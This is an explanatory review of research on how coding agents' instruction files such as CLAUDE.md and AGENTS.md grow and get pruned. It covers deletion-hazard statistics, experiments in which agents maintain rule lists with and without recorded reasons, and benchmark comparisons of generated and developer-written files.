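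### Why old rules might be hard to delete

Chakrabarti begins by arguing that rules are harder to remove than to add. The person or agent who adds a rule after a mistake knows exactly what went wrong. A maintainer who wants to shorten the file a year later may see only the rule, not the mistake that prompted it. If the rule still prevents that mistake, deleting it will bring the mistake back.

The maintainer could remove the rule and see whether the agent's work gets worse, but overlapping rules can make this test misleading. Suppose the tide-table project has the rule "Store all times in UTC" and another that tells the agent to take every timestamp from a helper function that returns UTC. Removing either rule alone may change nothing, because the other still leads the agent to use UTC. If the maintainer then removes both as unnecessary, the clock-change error can return.

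To rule out every such combination, the maintainer would have to test every subset of the rules. A file with *n* rules has 2ⁿ subsets, or about 550 billion for the median file's 39 instructions. That is a worst case, since few rules overlap and nobody would test them this way. But with the comment about the March clock change, the maintainer would only need to check whether the code can still save local time.

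In Chakrabarti's model, someone deletes a rule only if they can still find out why it was added and that reason shows the rule is no longer needed. If reasons become harder to find as rules age, older rules should be less likely to be deleted. This pattern does appear in the data, but other processes could also produce it, and Chakrabarti tested several.

A rule can become stale when a project changes, as when the project replaces the build tool the rule covers. If this were the main reason for deletion, older rules should be at greater risk, but the hazard of deletion fell by about 4% with each commit. The same result counts against the idea that files gradually turn to new concerns and leave old rules behind. Both processes may still occur if something else outweighs them.

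This test is less decisive than it seems because it measures age in commits. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that the median gap between commits was about one day for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files and about three days for Copilot's. Ten commits may therefore cover only a couple of weeks, and few requirements would go out of date in that time. Rules might go stale only over months, or when a new model makes them unnecessary.

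**Fragile wording.** Some rules may be poor from the start, perhaps because they are too vague or narrow, and people delete these early. The rules that remain are better on average, so the average risk of deletion falls even if no rule becomes safer with age. If 100 poor rules each have a 10% chance of deletion at every commit, and 100 sound ones each have a 1% chance, the average risk starts at 5.5%. After ten commits, about 35 poor rules and 90 sound ones remain, and the average risk is 3.5%. After 30 commits, it is 1.5%.

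Chakrabarti rejects this explanation because a curve of this kind fitted the data worse than a constant hazard did. But that result depends on the statistical method. A second method, which also uses repositories with very few deletions, gave the forgetting curve a fit of 0.66 and the fragile-wording curve 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. In another test, differences in risk between files accounted for only 4.8% of the decline. That test applied the same extra risk to every instruction in a file, so it could not detect differences between good and bad rules within a file.

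Fragile wording therefore remains a serious alternative explanation. Its fitted curve also implies a list that grows without limit between rewrites, though more slowly than in a straight line, so the list could keep growing even if nobody forgot anything.

Maintainers may have limited effort to spend on pruning and check only a few rules at each commit, however long the file is. Each rule's risk of deletion would then fall as the file grows, and older rules would tend to be in longer files. Chakrabarti found that files twice as long had about 1.7 times as many deletions. The number would have stayed the same if effort were completely fixed, and doubled if each rule's risk did not depend on file length, so limited effort probably explains part of the fall in risk with age. The risk still fell with age after Chakrabarti adjusted for file length.

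### What falling hazard does and does not support

None of these tests measures whether anyone forgot why a rule was added. Chakrabarti infers forgetting because the hazard has the predicted shape and the rival explanations fit less well. A simpler possibility is that people delete new text because they are still working on it. A developer who asks an agent for ten rules on Monday may remove three on Tuesday after seeing how the agent responds, then stop editing the file. The hazard would fall because the developer had finished, even if they remembered the reason for every rule.

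The timing of edits fits this account. In Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' sample, the median commit came 36.7 hours after the previous change to an instruction file. The median was 16.6 hours for commits that deleted individual lines and 0.8 hours for those that deleted whole sections. The researchers interpret these deletions as local cleanup. There were only 19 deletions, and the time since the previous change doesn't show how old the deleted text was, but the pattern looks more like finishing a draft than slowly losing track of old decisions.

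The half-life also seems too short for human forgetting to explain. Three commits may span only a few days, and most developers can remember for that long why they wrote a rule. Developer turnover is unlikely to explain the half-life either, because Shanto and colleagues found that the median instruction file had a single recorded contributor. Forgetting is more plausible when an agent maintains the file, since it starts each session without the conversation that led to the rule. But the agent would then usually lose the reason by the next session, so it is less clear why the hazard should keep falling over several commits.

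Chakrabarti's best observational evidence for forgetting is that authors delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people do. Within the same commit and section, authors deleted their own instructions 1.16 times as often as other people's. This would be expected if people forget why rules exist, because a rule's author is more likely to know the reason for it. But authors are also more likely to be revising their own recent work, and may feel freer to delete it than a colleague's.

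Matching errors could also distort the result. When the program fails to recognize a reworded instruction, it records a deletion that never happened. Chakrabarti argues that such errors make the decline in deletion hazard look smaller than it is. That would be true if people reworded old and new instructions equally often. If they mostly reword new ones, which seems likely while a draft is still changing, the errors would make the decline look larger.

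Growth may reflect a project's changing needs rather than poor maintenance. Real projects add features, tools and contributors, whereas Chakrabarti's model assumes fixed requirements, so any lasting growth in it must be surplus. In Shanto and colleagues' data, pull requests for new features accounted for 33.9% of heading changes, more than any other kind. Someone who adds a payment system may have good reason to add five rules about payments. The repository data show how many instructions a file gained, but not how many were unnecessary. Chakrabarti's experiments with recorded reasons test the mechanism more directly, though in much simpler settings.

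### How many rules have a recorded reason?

The explanation also depends on how often the files give a reason for an instruction. Chakrabarti searched for phrases such as "because" and "so that" and found them in only 0.9% of instructions. Zarzycki's census used models to look for reasons and found none in 74.0% of directives, which leaves about a quarter with one. Both results may be roughly right, because the methods count different things.

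A keyword search misses reasons that use other words. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues quote the rule "Avoid hard-coded waits to prevent timing issues in CI environments", which gives a reason without either of those phrases. Chakrabarti's program also splits text into sentences, so it separates a rule from any explanation in the next sentence. Zarzycki's models divided the text by meaning and could keep the rule and explanation together. They may also have applied that label too often, and no person checked it. The projects in the two studies also differ.

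A record of what went wrong is more useful than a general reason to someone deciding whether to delete a rule. "To prevent timing issues" explains the purpose of the rule about waits, but it doesn't identify a test that failed or provide a way to tell whether the problem still exists. Such records are much rarer than general reasons. Only about one repository in ten in the census cites an incident or other evidence for any of its rules.

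A reason missing from the file may still be in the project's history. In one of Chakrabarti's experiments, a model used the commit history to reconstruct why each rule existed, though some of those reasons may be wrong.

Files with a reason phrase had a 33% lower risk of a wholesale rewrite, after adjustment for size and age. Recorded reasons may help maintainers prune a file before it needs a rewrite. But careful maintainers may also be more likely both to write reasons and to keep their files in order. A closer test of the theory would check whether people delete individual old rules more often when the reasons for them are recorded.

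### The makers' advice on length

Anthropic tells users to aim for fewer than 200 lines in each CLAUDE.md because a longer file takes up more of the context window and Claude follows it less reliably. The first reason follows from how Claude Code loads the file. Anthropic's documentation gives no measurement for the second, or for the choice of 200. Chakrabarti cites benchmarks in which models satisfy fewer requirements as the number increases, but these do not test coding agents with real instruction files.

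Many files exceed the target. In late 2025, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found that CLAUDE.md files averaged 287 lines and Copilot's instruction files 310. AGENTS.md files averaged 142 lines but varied much more.

Splitting a long CLAUDE.md into imported files does not save space in the context window, because Claude Code loads them all together. Moving guidance into path-specific rules and skills does save space and can make CLAUDE.md much shorter, but the project may still have just as many rules to maintain. Comments for maintainers make the file longer for people to read but don't add to what Claude Code loads.

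Anthropic gives more specific advice about adding rules than about deleting them. For deletion, it recommends reviewing the files periodically. These reviews have to be planned because a mistake prompts someone to add a rule straight away, but nothing prompts them to delete a rule when it stops being useful. If a new file gained the average 4.7 instructions per commit, with one line for each, it would pass 200 lines after about 43 commits, or about six weeks at one commit a day.

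## What happens when an agent maintains the file alone?

In controlled tests, agents that maintained a list of rules without a record of the reasons for them made the list about three times as long as necessary, and the extra rules did not improve the results. When each agent could read the reasons earlier maintainers had recorded, the lists stayed close to the necessary length on average. Chakrabarti ran these tests because commit histories alone could not show why instruction files grow in public repositories. However, the lists in the main test had only a few rules each, and the evidence on real instruction files is much more limited.

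### A test with hidden requirements

To judge whether a list is too long, a researcher has to know what it must achieve. Real repositories don't specify this, so Chakrabarti built test cases from IFEval, a public benchmark of writing requests with requirements that a program can check. For example, a request might ask for a notice about a library's new opening hours, in exactly three sentences and without commas. Chakrabarti hid the requirements and had a model reduce the request to its general objective, which in this example would be to write the notice.

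Two models then work on the case. The executor writes the notice, and the maintainer edits the list of rules that the executor follows. Each round has four steps:

1. The executor writes a response under the current rules.
2. A program checks the response against two of the hidden requirements, chosen at random.
3. A new maintainer, with no memory of earlier rounds, receives the rules, the response and the results. A failed check produces a vague complaint, and a passed check produces only the word that something passed.
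4. The maintainer adds rules, deletes rules or leaves the list alone. It cannot reword a rule.

If the notice has five sentences, the complaint is "the response has the wrong number of sentences", so the maintainer has to guess the right number. Suppose it adds the rule "Write exactly four sentences" and gets the same complaint. The next maintainer sees that rule but can't tell whether it worked, so it may add a second rule and leave the first in place. It is also never told how many requirements there are or which rule led to a pass.

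In one version of the test, the maintainer must attach a prompt comment to every rule it adds. This is a note for later maintainers, and the software removes it before the executor reads the list. An invented comment in the study's format might look like this:

```
Write exactly three sentences.
# round 4 | hypothesis: the answer is 3, because 2 and 4 both failed
#   | for: "the response has the wrong number of sentences", since round 1
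#   | refuted if: the complaint returns while this rule is in the list
#   | ruled out: 2 sentences, 4 sentences
```

The comment records which guesses have failed and what result would justify deleting the rule, so a maintainer who reads it doesn't have to find that out again.

Chakrabarti scored the lists on two measures:

```
excess size = rules in the final list / rules in the reference list − 1
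constraint satisfaction = requirements met / requirements checked
```

The reference list is the benchmark's original instructions. If that list has two rules and the maintainer ends with five, the excess size is 150%.

### Results after 51 rounds

The longest run covered 184 cases, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both executor and maintainer. The reference lists had 2.2 rules on average.

| What the maintainer could read beside the rules | Final number of rules | Excess size | Constraint satisfaction |
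|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments from a fixed pool | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Comments from earlier maintainers of the same list | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

The average without comments is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 105 points on either side, but even the lower end of that interval is far above the result with comments. Maintainers without comments also rewrote the whole file more often, 0.41 times per case against 0.14 with comments, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. Most of these rewrites came after the file had grown for several rounds, much as they do in public repositories.

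The maintainers' lists satisfied an equally low share of the requirements in both versions. In a separate check, the reference rules satisfied 85.6% of the requirements and an empty list satisfied 22.2%, so the maintainers closed only about a third of that gap. Comments made the lists shorter but no more effective. Chakrabarti suggests that the vague feedback limits how many requirements the lists can satisfy.

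A list of the right length can also contain the wrong rules. In a shorter run of 15 rounds, 38.5% of the commented lists ended with the same number of rules as the reference but satisfied only 33.8% of the requirements checked. Another 35.9% ended too short, 15.1% too long and 10.4% empty, so the average excess is near zero partly because short lists offset long ones. In 2.6% of cases, the list ended empty because a maintainer with comments had deleted something that an earlier one had correctly learned.

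### What makes a comment useful

A maintainer that writes comments might do better just because writing them forces it to think. To test this, Chakrabarti ran 64 cases for 15 rounds, three times each, with four kinds of maintainer. This comparison measures excess size against a slightly shorter reference, because 17.3% of the benchmark's instructions made no difference to the executor.

| Maintainer | Excess size |
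|---|---|
| Writes and reads no comments | 56.0% |
| Writes comments, but later maintainers never see them | 35.9% |
| Writes comments, but reads ones from unrelated cases | −0.2% |
| Writes comments and reads those for its own list | 12.7% |

Writing the comments without reading them produced almost half of the reduction, and reading them produced the rest. Writing may help because a maintainer that has to state a hypothesis and its evidence adds fewer hasty rules.

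The maintainers that read unrelated comments ended with the shortest lists, but their constraint satisfaction was 5.1 points lower than with the right comments, presumably because they had deleted rules that the executor needed. A shorter file is therefore weak evidence that its maintainer understood it, including when an agent has cut a CLAUDE.md in half.

The format of the comments also mattered. The excess size was 83.6% when maintainers wrote a free-form narrative, close to the 84.1% without comments in that run, and −6.0% when they used the full format. Leaving out one field, either the later results or the failed guesses, made the lists 16 to 22 points longer. Chakrabarti calls this a material loss, but with one run of 64 cases, neither difference is clearly above zero. Chakrabarti chose the format after five others had failed in the same kind of test, so it may work less well on other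 cases.

People who add comments by hand can forget to say when a rule should be deleted. In the tide-table example, the comment "Added after the March clock change shifted every forecast by an hour" records a real failure but gives no such condition. It might be more useful to a maintainer if it also said "delete if the service stops storing times".

Comments worked best when the executor could not see them. When Chakrabarti left them visible to the executor in most rounds, the lists ended 28.5% over the reference, compared with −0.1% when the software removed them, and satisfaction did not clearly change. Chakrabarti asks why prompts don't have comments yet, but Claude Code already has a form of them. It strips HTML comments when it loads CLAUDE.md, although Anthropic notes that it keeps those inside code blocks. An agent that edits CLAUDE.md using only what it loaded at launch would therefore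 miss the stripped comments, like the maintainer that had none, so a project that relies on them should have the agent open the file before it deletes anything.

### Stronger maintainers write longer lists

Chakrabarti's experiment bears on whether a more capable model keeps a tidier list. It changed only the maintainer and kept Haiku 4.5 as the executor, over 15 rounds and 64 cases. The third column below combines the published ratios with the published effect of comments.

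| Maintainer | Size without comments, as a multiple of the reference | Size with comments | Satisfaction without comments | Change in satisfaction with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.68 | about 0.97 | 40.9% | −1.8 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.07 | about 1.2 | 38.5% | +2.9 points |
| Opus 5 | 6.72 | about 3.2 | 45.3% | +8.3 points |

Without comments, Opus 5 built lists four times as long as Haiku's, with a gain in satisfaction of about four points. It reached that length in 15 rounds, whereas Haiku's lists were only about three times the reference length after 51. The study does not establish why, but a stronger model may think of more possible explanations for a vague complaint and write a rule for each.

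Comments removed more rules from Opus 5's lists than from the others, and Opus 5 was the only maintainer for which they also improved satisfaction by more than chance would easily explain. But its lists still ended at about three times the reference length. The near-perfect result of 1.4% comes from the weakest of the three maintainers, so for a team that uses a stronger model, comments will probably slow the growth but may not stop it. It is unknown whether Opus 5's lists would have kept growing after round 15.

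### Systems that learn from feedback

Other researchers had already built systems in which a model maintains its own notes. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), the model answers a question, judges its answer without access to the correct one, and then rewrites its notes to add, refine or remove strategies.

This can work very well when the tasks resemble each other. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles without the notes and 99% with them, because it had saved a short Python program that tries every combination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept calculating by hand, only went from 12% to 14%. Suzgun and colleagues also found that smaller models gained little, and that a faulty strategy in the notes could spread to similar questions. Sometimes the curator deleted part of the notes and left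 only a remark that the previous content was preserved.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded an extreme case of such a loss in *Agentic Context Engineering*. When they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model compressed notes of 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 122 in one step. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. They call this context collapse and attribute it to having a model rewrite the whole text each time.

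The ACE system avoids full rewrites. A model called the generator attempts a task and marks which notes helped or misled it. A reflector then draws lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns them into short entries. Ordinary code adds these to the existing notes, leaving the older text unchanged. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed, and a later step merges entries with nearly the same meaning.

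On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated email and other applications, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. The average still reached 57.2% when the reflector had no correct answers to learn from, because the agent could see whether its code ran. The notes could lower scores when feedback was poorer. On a task of labelling financial documents, the model scored 70.7% without notes and 67.3% when ACE updated them during the test without correct answers.

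Zhang and colleagues conclude that notes should be long and detailed, because a model can pick out what is relevant. Chakrabarti's seemingly opposite advice comes from a study of a different kind of text. A note saying that an email service returns 20 messages per page does little harm when the task has nothing to do with email, but a rule to write exactly three sentences affects every response, whether or not the project still needs it. Real instruction files have both kinds, so advice on length that suits one part of a CLAUDE.md may not suit another.

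### The comparison with comments

Chakrabarti compared both systems with prompt comments on two harder sets of cases, CodeIF and WildIFEval. The hidden requirements in CodeIF are programming conventions, such as names and imports. Those in WildIFEval come from real users' requests about content, format, tone and length. A program can't check these reliably, so a language model judged the responses. Each set had 32 cases and six rounds, with Sonnet 5 as the maintainer.

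| Maintainer | CodeIF: excess size | CodeIF: satisfaction | WildIFEval: excess size | WildIFEval: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 1.7% | 34.4% | 38.5% | 42.7% |
| ACE-style | 29.9% | 28.3% | 95.7% | 40.9% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 101.0% | 33.2% | 305.7% | 48.8% |
| Prompt comments | −32.7% | 35.7% | 14.5% | 47.8% |

The maintainer with comments produced the shortest lists, and no other method clearly satisfied more requirements. It used about twice as many tokens per round as the maintainer without comments, but fewer than ACE or Dynamic Cheatsheet. On CodeIF, however, its lists were 32.7% shorter than the reference and satisfied barely a third of the requirements, so they are more likely to be incomplete than efficient.

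The comparison may be unfair to the two older systems. Both were built to collect advice, but Chakrabarti adapted them to write binding rules, so every unnecessary entry constrained the executor. They also had only six rounds to learn. The original ACE makes up to five passes over a set of training tasks, and prunes only when entries overlap or the notes reach a length limit, which is unlikely within six rounds. The results show that the adapted methods produce long lists of rules, but not how well either would maintain the descriptive parts of a CLAUDE.md.

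The vague complaints are also unrealistic, since a code reviewer would normally name the convention the agent broke. In another CodeIF run, the judge did name the convention, and comments still reduced the lists by 26.8 points, with a small and uncertain drop in satisfaction.

### Pruning real instruction files

Chakrabarti also tried comments on 11 instruction files from public repositories. Each file had undergone a wholesale rewrite, which provided an old version to prune and a newer one to compare it with. The old versions lacked the required comments, so Opus 5.5 read each project's history up to the rewrite and wrote a comment for each instruction, explaining why it existed, what had happened since and what a maintainer should do next.

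Sonnet 5 then pruned each old file once with these comments and once without. To test the results, Haiku 4.5 attempted 37 tasks from later commits, under each version of the file. Two other models judged whether its work followed the instructions kept in the project's own rewrite. There were 680 task-instruction pairs.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions satisfied |
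|---|---|---|
| Before the project's rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by the agent without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by the agent with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

With comments, the agent deleted more, and its version scored 6.6 points higher than the one pruned without comments. It scored only 2.1 points higher than the original file, and Chakrabarti reports no test of whether that difference could be chance. The safest reading is that comments let the agent remove about 17% of the file without harm. The pruned file still had 92 instructions, which made it more than twice as long as the median file in Chakrabarti's repository data.

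It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference. The agent with comments received information from the project's history and recommendations from a stronger model, while the other agent received neither. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same history and vary only whether it came as reasons attached to rules. Oddly, deleting just 6% of a file without comments lowered satisfaction as much as the projects' own rewrites, which deleted about 75%. The agent may have removed a few important rules, or the measurement may be noisy, since all the results come from one pruning run on 11 files.

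The comparison with the projects' rewrites is also skewed, because Chakrabarti kept only tasks on which the response under the old file followed at least one instruction. This favours the old file, and probably also the two pruned versions that still resemble it. The scores also count both judges equally, although on 25 pairs where they disagreed, a person's labels matched one judge 22 times and the other twice.

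Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning, since an agent will sometimes delete a rule whose reason still holds. Claude Code's `/doctor` checkup is more cautious than the approach used in the tests. According to Anthropic, it proposes cutting what Claude can work out from the code, such as directory layouts and dependency lists, and keeps pitfalls and the reasons behind decisions.

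### Agents that revised their own rules for 70 cycles

The longest programming effort of this kind is SATLUTION, which Yu, Liang and colleagues built at NVIDIA and described in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025). Its agents improve SAT solvers, programs that determine whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They worked in Cursor with two Claude models, one for planning and one for coding, and started from five solvers entered in a 2024 competition. Over 70 cycles, the agents changed both the solvers' code and the rules that governed their own work.

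Yu and colleagues wrote the first rules themselves, as a set of Markdown instructions that they refined by trial and error. The instructions explained the goal and some basic techniques, prohibited shortcuts such as guessing an answer, and set out how the agents should test and document each version. They also required the agents to keep the rules up to date, which led to six rule files in `.cursor/rules/`, with names such as `02_critical_correctness.md` and `04_forbidden_patterns.md`.

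After each cycle, an analysis program looked for compile errors, wrong answers, missing documentation and new kinds of failure, and proposed changes to the rules. An update program inserted the changes and saved a numbered copy of the rules each time. If a solver had guessed that a formula was unsolvable, for example, the system could add a block to the forbidden patterns with a code sample and the reason for the ban. Later agents therefore had some of the information that Chakrabarti's comments provide. Scripts checked many of the rules before a solver could start testing, so compliance depended less on the model than it does with an ordinary CLAUDE.md.

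People still controlled how the system measured success. They built one program to verify answers and another to run each solver on 400 problems across 800 processors, and they designed the feedback from both. They also withheld the competition's main score from the agents until after cycle 33, so that the agents would improve the solvers in general instead of optimizing for that score. Few software projects can test an agent's work so completely after every change.

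In the researchers' own runs of the 2025 competition problems, the best solver solved 347, compared with 334 for that year's winner. It is unknown how much the self-revised rules contributed to this. Two other findings concern the value of the human-written rules. In an early trial of 20 cycles without them, seven cycles failed and eight produced much slower or weaker solvers. Yu and colleagues also report that agents relying only on rules they had developed themselves did consistently worse, but give no figures.

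The researchers report no comparison between a run in which the system revised the human-written rules and one in which the same starting rules stayed fixed. They would have needed this comparison to measure the effect of the revisions. They also don't report how long the rule files became or whether the system ever deleted a rule. All the revisions they describe add a rule or make one stricter.

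## Do rules written by agents help as much as rules written by people?

In the main experiment on this question, files that agents generated did slightly worse than files that developers had committed, and neither clearly changed how many tasks the agents completed. The generated files were drafts from commands such as `/init`. Researchers have done much less testing of rules written after an agent's mistake, but in one small, purpose-built project such rules had a large effect on Claude Haiku 4.5.

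### Generated and committed files on the same tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' performance on the same programming tasks with no instruction file, with a generated file and with the developers' file. The researchers took 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an existing benchmark built from 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file, so the researchers also built CTXBench, which has 138 tasks drawn from past pull requests in 12 less popular Python projects with developer-written files. Those files average 641 words.

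Many of those pull requests had poor descriptions and no tests, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 write a detailed description of each task and tests for the result. They inspected the descriptions and corrected tests that fitted the original solution too closely. They counted a task as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

The experiment used four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each generated its own instruction files with the command its maker recommends and attempted each task once per version.

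Agent-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on CTXBench. Both differences could easily be chance (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37). (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect.) Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could also be chance (p = 0.21). The rate rose for every agent except Claude Code.

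The direct comparison favoured the developers' files over the agent-written ones (p = 0.038). Based on the averages, the gap was 4.4 points, or about six of the 138 tasks per agent, although the paper's introduction gives it as 7%. This was one of four comparisons, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, so the evidence that developers' files are better is suggestive at most.

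The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate agents' writing from people's. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the committed files differed enough from generated ones that people had probably written or edited them, but public files often have mixed authorship. The experiment mainly compares unedited generated files with files that projects chose to keep.

Stronger models did not reliably write better instruction files. When GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder used files written by GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 instead of their own, their success rose by 2% on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 3% on CTXBench.

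### Why the files raised costs

The effect on cost was clearer. The table gives the average cost of one CTXBench attempt in US dollars.

| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Averaged over the four models, generated files added 23% to the cost and developers' files about 19%. On SWE-bench Lite, generated files added 20%.

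Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the cost mainly to agents following the files. Agents used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests, searched more and read more when they had a file. GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files, which the researchers take as a sign that the extra instructions made the tasks harder.

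Eight of the 12 developer-written instruction files had an overview of the code, as did nearly all the files that Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen generated. These overviews did not reduce the number of steps agents needed to reach a file that the original pull request changed. GPT-5.1 mini even took longer, because it searched for the instruction file and reread it when the text was already in its context.

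Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to information missing from the repository's other documentation. That advice fits their results, but their tests could not measure whether instruction files get agents to follow a project's conventions, which is one of the files' main purposes. The tests were meant to pass any code that solved the task as described, even if it ignored those conventions. In the tide-table project, code that saves local times could pass every test except one covering a clock change. The experiment is good evidence about well-described Python tasks, but weaker evidence about conventions or about languages that models handle less well.

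### Why another study found shorter runs

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that Codex finished faster with a project's committed AGENTS.md file. They ran it with gpt-5.2-codex on 124 merged pull requests from 10 repositories, once with the file and once without. With the file, the median run time fell by 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median amount of text and code the model generated fell by 16.6%.

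Khatri (2026) tried to explain the disagreement in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* by running two agents on the same repositories. The study compared giving the agents no file, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or a set of wiki pages they could consult.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Result with committed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 138, averaging 119 changed lines | Success up 2.4 points (could be chance); cost up about 19% |
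| Lulla and colleagues | gpt-5.2-codex | 124, with at most 100 changed lines | Median time down 28.6%; success not measured |
| Khatri | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 | 15 for Sonnet, 17 for GPT-5.5 | Success up 2.3 points for Sonnet and down 1.9 for GPT-5.5 (both could be chance) |

Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed partly because one used Codex and the other Claude. But only one of the four models that Gloaguen and colleagues tested was Claude. Another was GPT-5.2 in Codex, a setup close to the one Lulla and colleagues used. GPT-5.2's average number of steps rose from 12.1 to 13.6 when it had the developers' files.

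Who wrote the files doesn't explain the disagreement either, since costs rose with both developer-written and generated files. The way the files were selected might explain it. Lulla and colleagues kept only repositories with a single AGENTS.md that covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose, so their files may have been more useful than average.

The two studies also use different measures. In Lulla and colleagues' runs, input tokens outnumbered output tokens by about 60 to 1, and the median number of input tokens was slightly higher when the file was present. A typical run could therefore finish sooner and produce fewer output tokens without costing less. The other study's cost figures include all input tokens.

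A shorter run may also be less thorough. Lulla and colleagues checked 50 outputs to make sure they were real attempts, but did not test whether the code worked. A shorter run is a benefit if the file helps the agent go straight to the right change, but it may not be if the agent skips a check. Their tasks were also smaller than those in the other study, which leaves less room for the extra testing and exploration that raised costs there.

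Khatri found one case in which a specific instruction probably saved time. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it. Average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. These results come from five tasks and a later, exploratory analysis, and neither is statistically significant. In the firebase repository, runs took longer with the extra context, and GPT-5.5's times barely changed in any repository. A file's effect on time may depend on whether it includes a warning about something slow.

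Khatri's study was too small to settle whether there was an effect on success. Khatri estimates that it would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that finding a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. The study's more useful evidence comes from four attempts that narrowly failed. In one, the agent had already learned the relevant rule from the code but implemented the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that in these cases the agents lacked programming skill, not information the file could have supplied.

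### Does it matter which rules the file contains?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group that built ACE) report in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that randomly chosen rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks in Python. Most tasks were too easy or too hard for rules to change the result, so the researchers kept 58 that the agent had solved once or twice in three attempts.

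| Rules in CLAUDE.md | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Best-practice rules, chosen by hand | 63.8% |
| Three random rule files from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Popular rules | 60.3% |
| Popular rules with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Rules for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Rules for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that any set of rules makes the agent work more carefully. A simpler explanation is that the run without rules was unlucky. None of the differences between individual conditions was statistically significant. The researchers rely on all seven sets of rules beating the run without rules, which would be unlikely by chance if the seven comparisons were independent (p = 0.008). But all seven were compared with the same 58 attempts without rules, so if those attempts happened to go badly, every set would look good.

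That may well have happened. In the next experiment, the agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks without rules. It had solved only two more tasks with either of the best two rule sets, and two fewer with each of the sets at 56.9%. The study is therefore little evidence that rules help in general, and even less that random rules help.

It also doesn't show that the content of a project's own rules is unimportant. The researchers focused on advice that could apply to any project and left out project-specific rules, which made up 64.9% of those they collected from GitHub. Project-specific rules can include facts that a random rule about React components would not, such as that the tide service stores times in UTC.

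The evidence on prohibitions comes from a separate test with 18 hand-chosen rules and 35 tasks. Zhang and colleagues removed one rule at a time and checked whether success changed by more than five points. The three rules whose removal made results worse were all prohibitions: do not refactor unrelated code, do not add dependencies and do not change unrelated files. The four whose removal improved results all told the agent to do something, such as follow the code style or handle edge cases. Removing any of the other 11 made little difference.

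Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" had the largest effect, lowering success by 20 points, or seven tasks. This was the only rule with an individually significant effect, and the effect would not be significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. The split between prohibitions and positive instructions also disappears with a threshold of ten points instead of five.

The benchmark may favour these three prohibitions because they keep an agent's changes small, and an agent succeeds by fixing one bug without breaking existing tests. A rule such as "Follow the code style" can improve code in ways the tests don't measure, so teams should be cautious about turning every rule into a prohibition based on this evidence.

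### Do agents follow long files less well?

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested Anthropic's claim that Claude follows longer files less reliably. It found no detectable effect of length across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Sonnet 4.6.

McMillan put one rule in the file, requiring every new or changed function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`. A program could check this for each function, and no model wrote the comment without being told to. Ordinary project guidance filled the rest of the file to the required length.

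| Length of CLAUDE.md | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% |
| 500 lines | 64.0% |

Changing the rule's position, splitting the guidance across several files, and adding a contradictory instruction to AGENTS.md also made no detectable difference. The contradictory instruction told the agent not to put such comments inside functions. Sonnet 4.6 followed the original rule 63.7% of the time without it and 64.1% with it.

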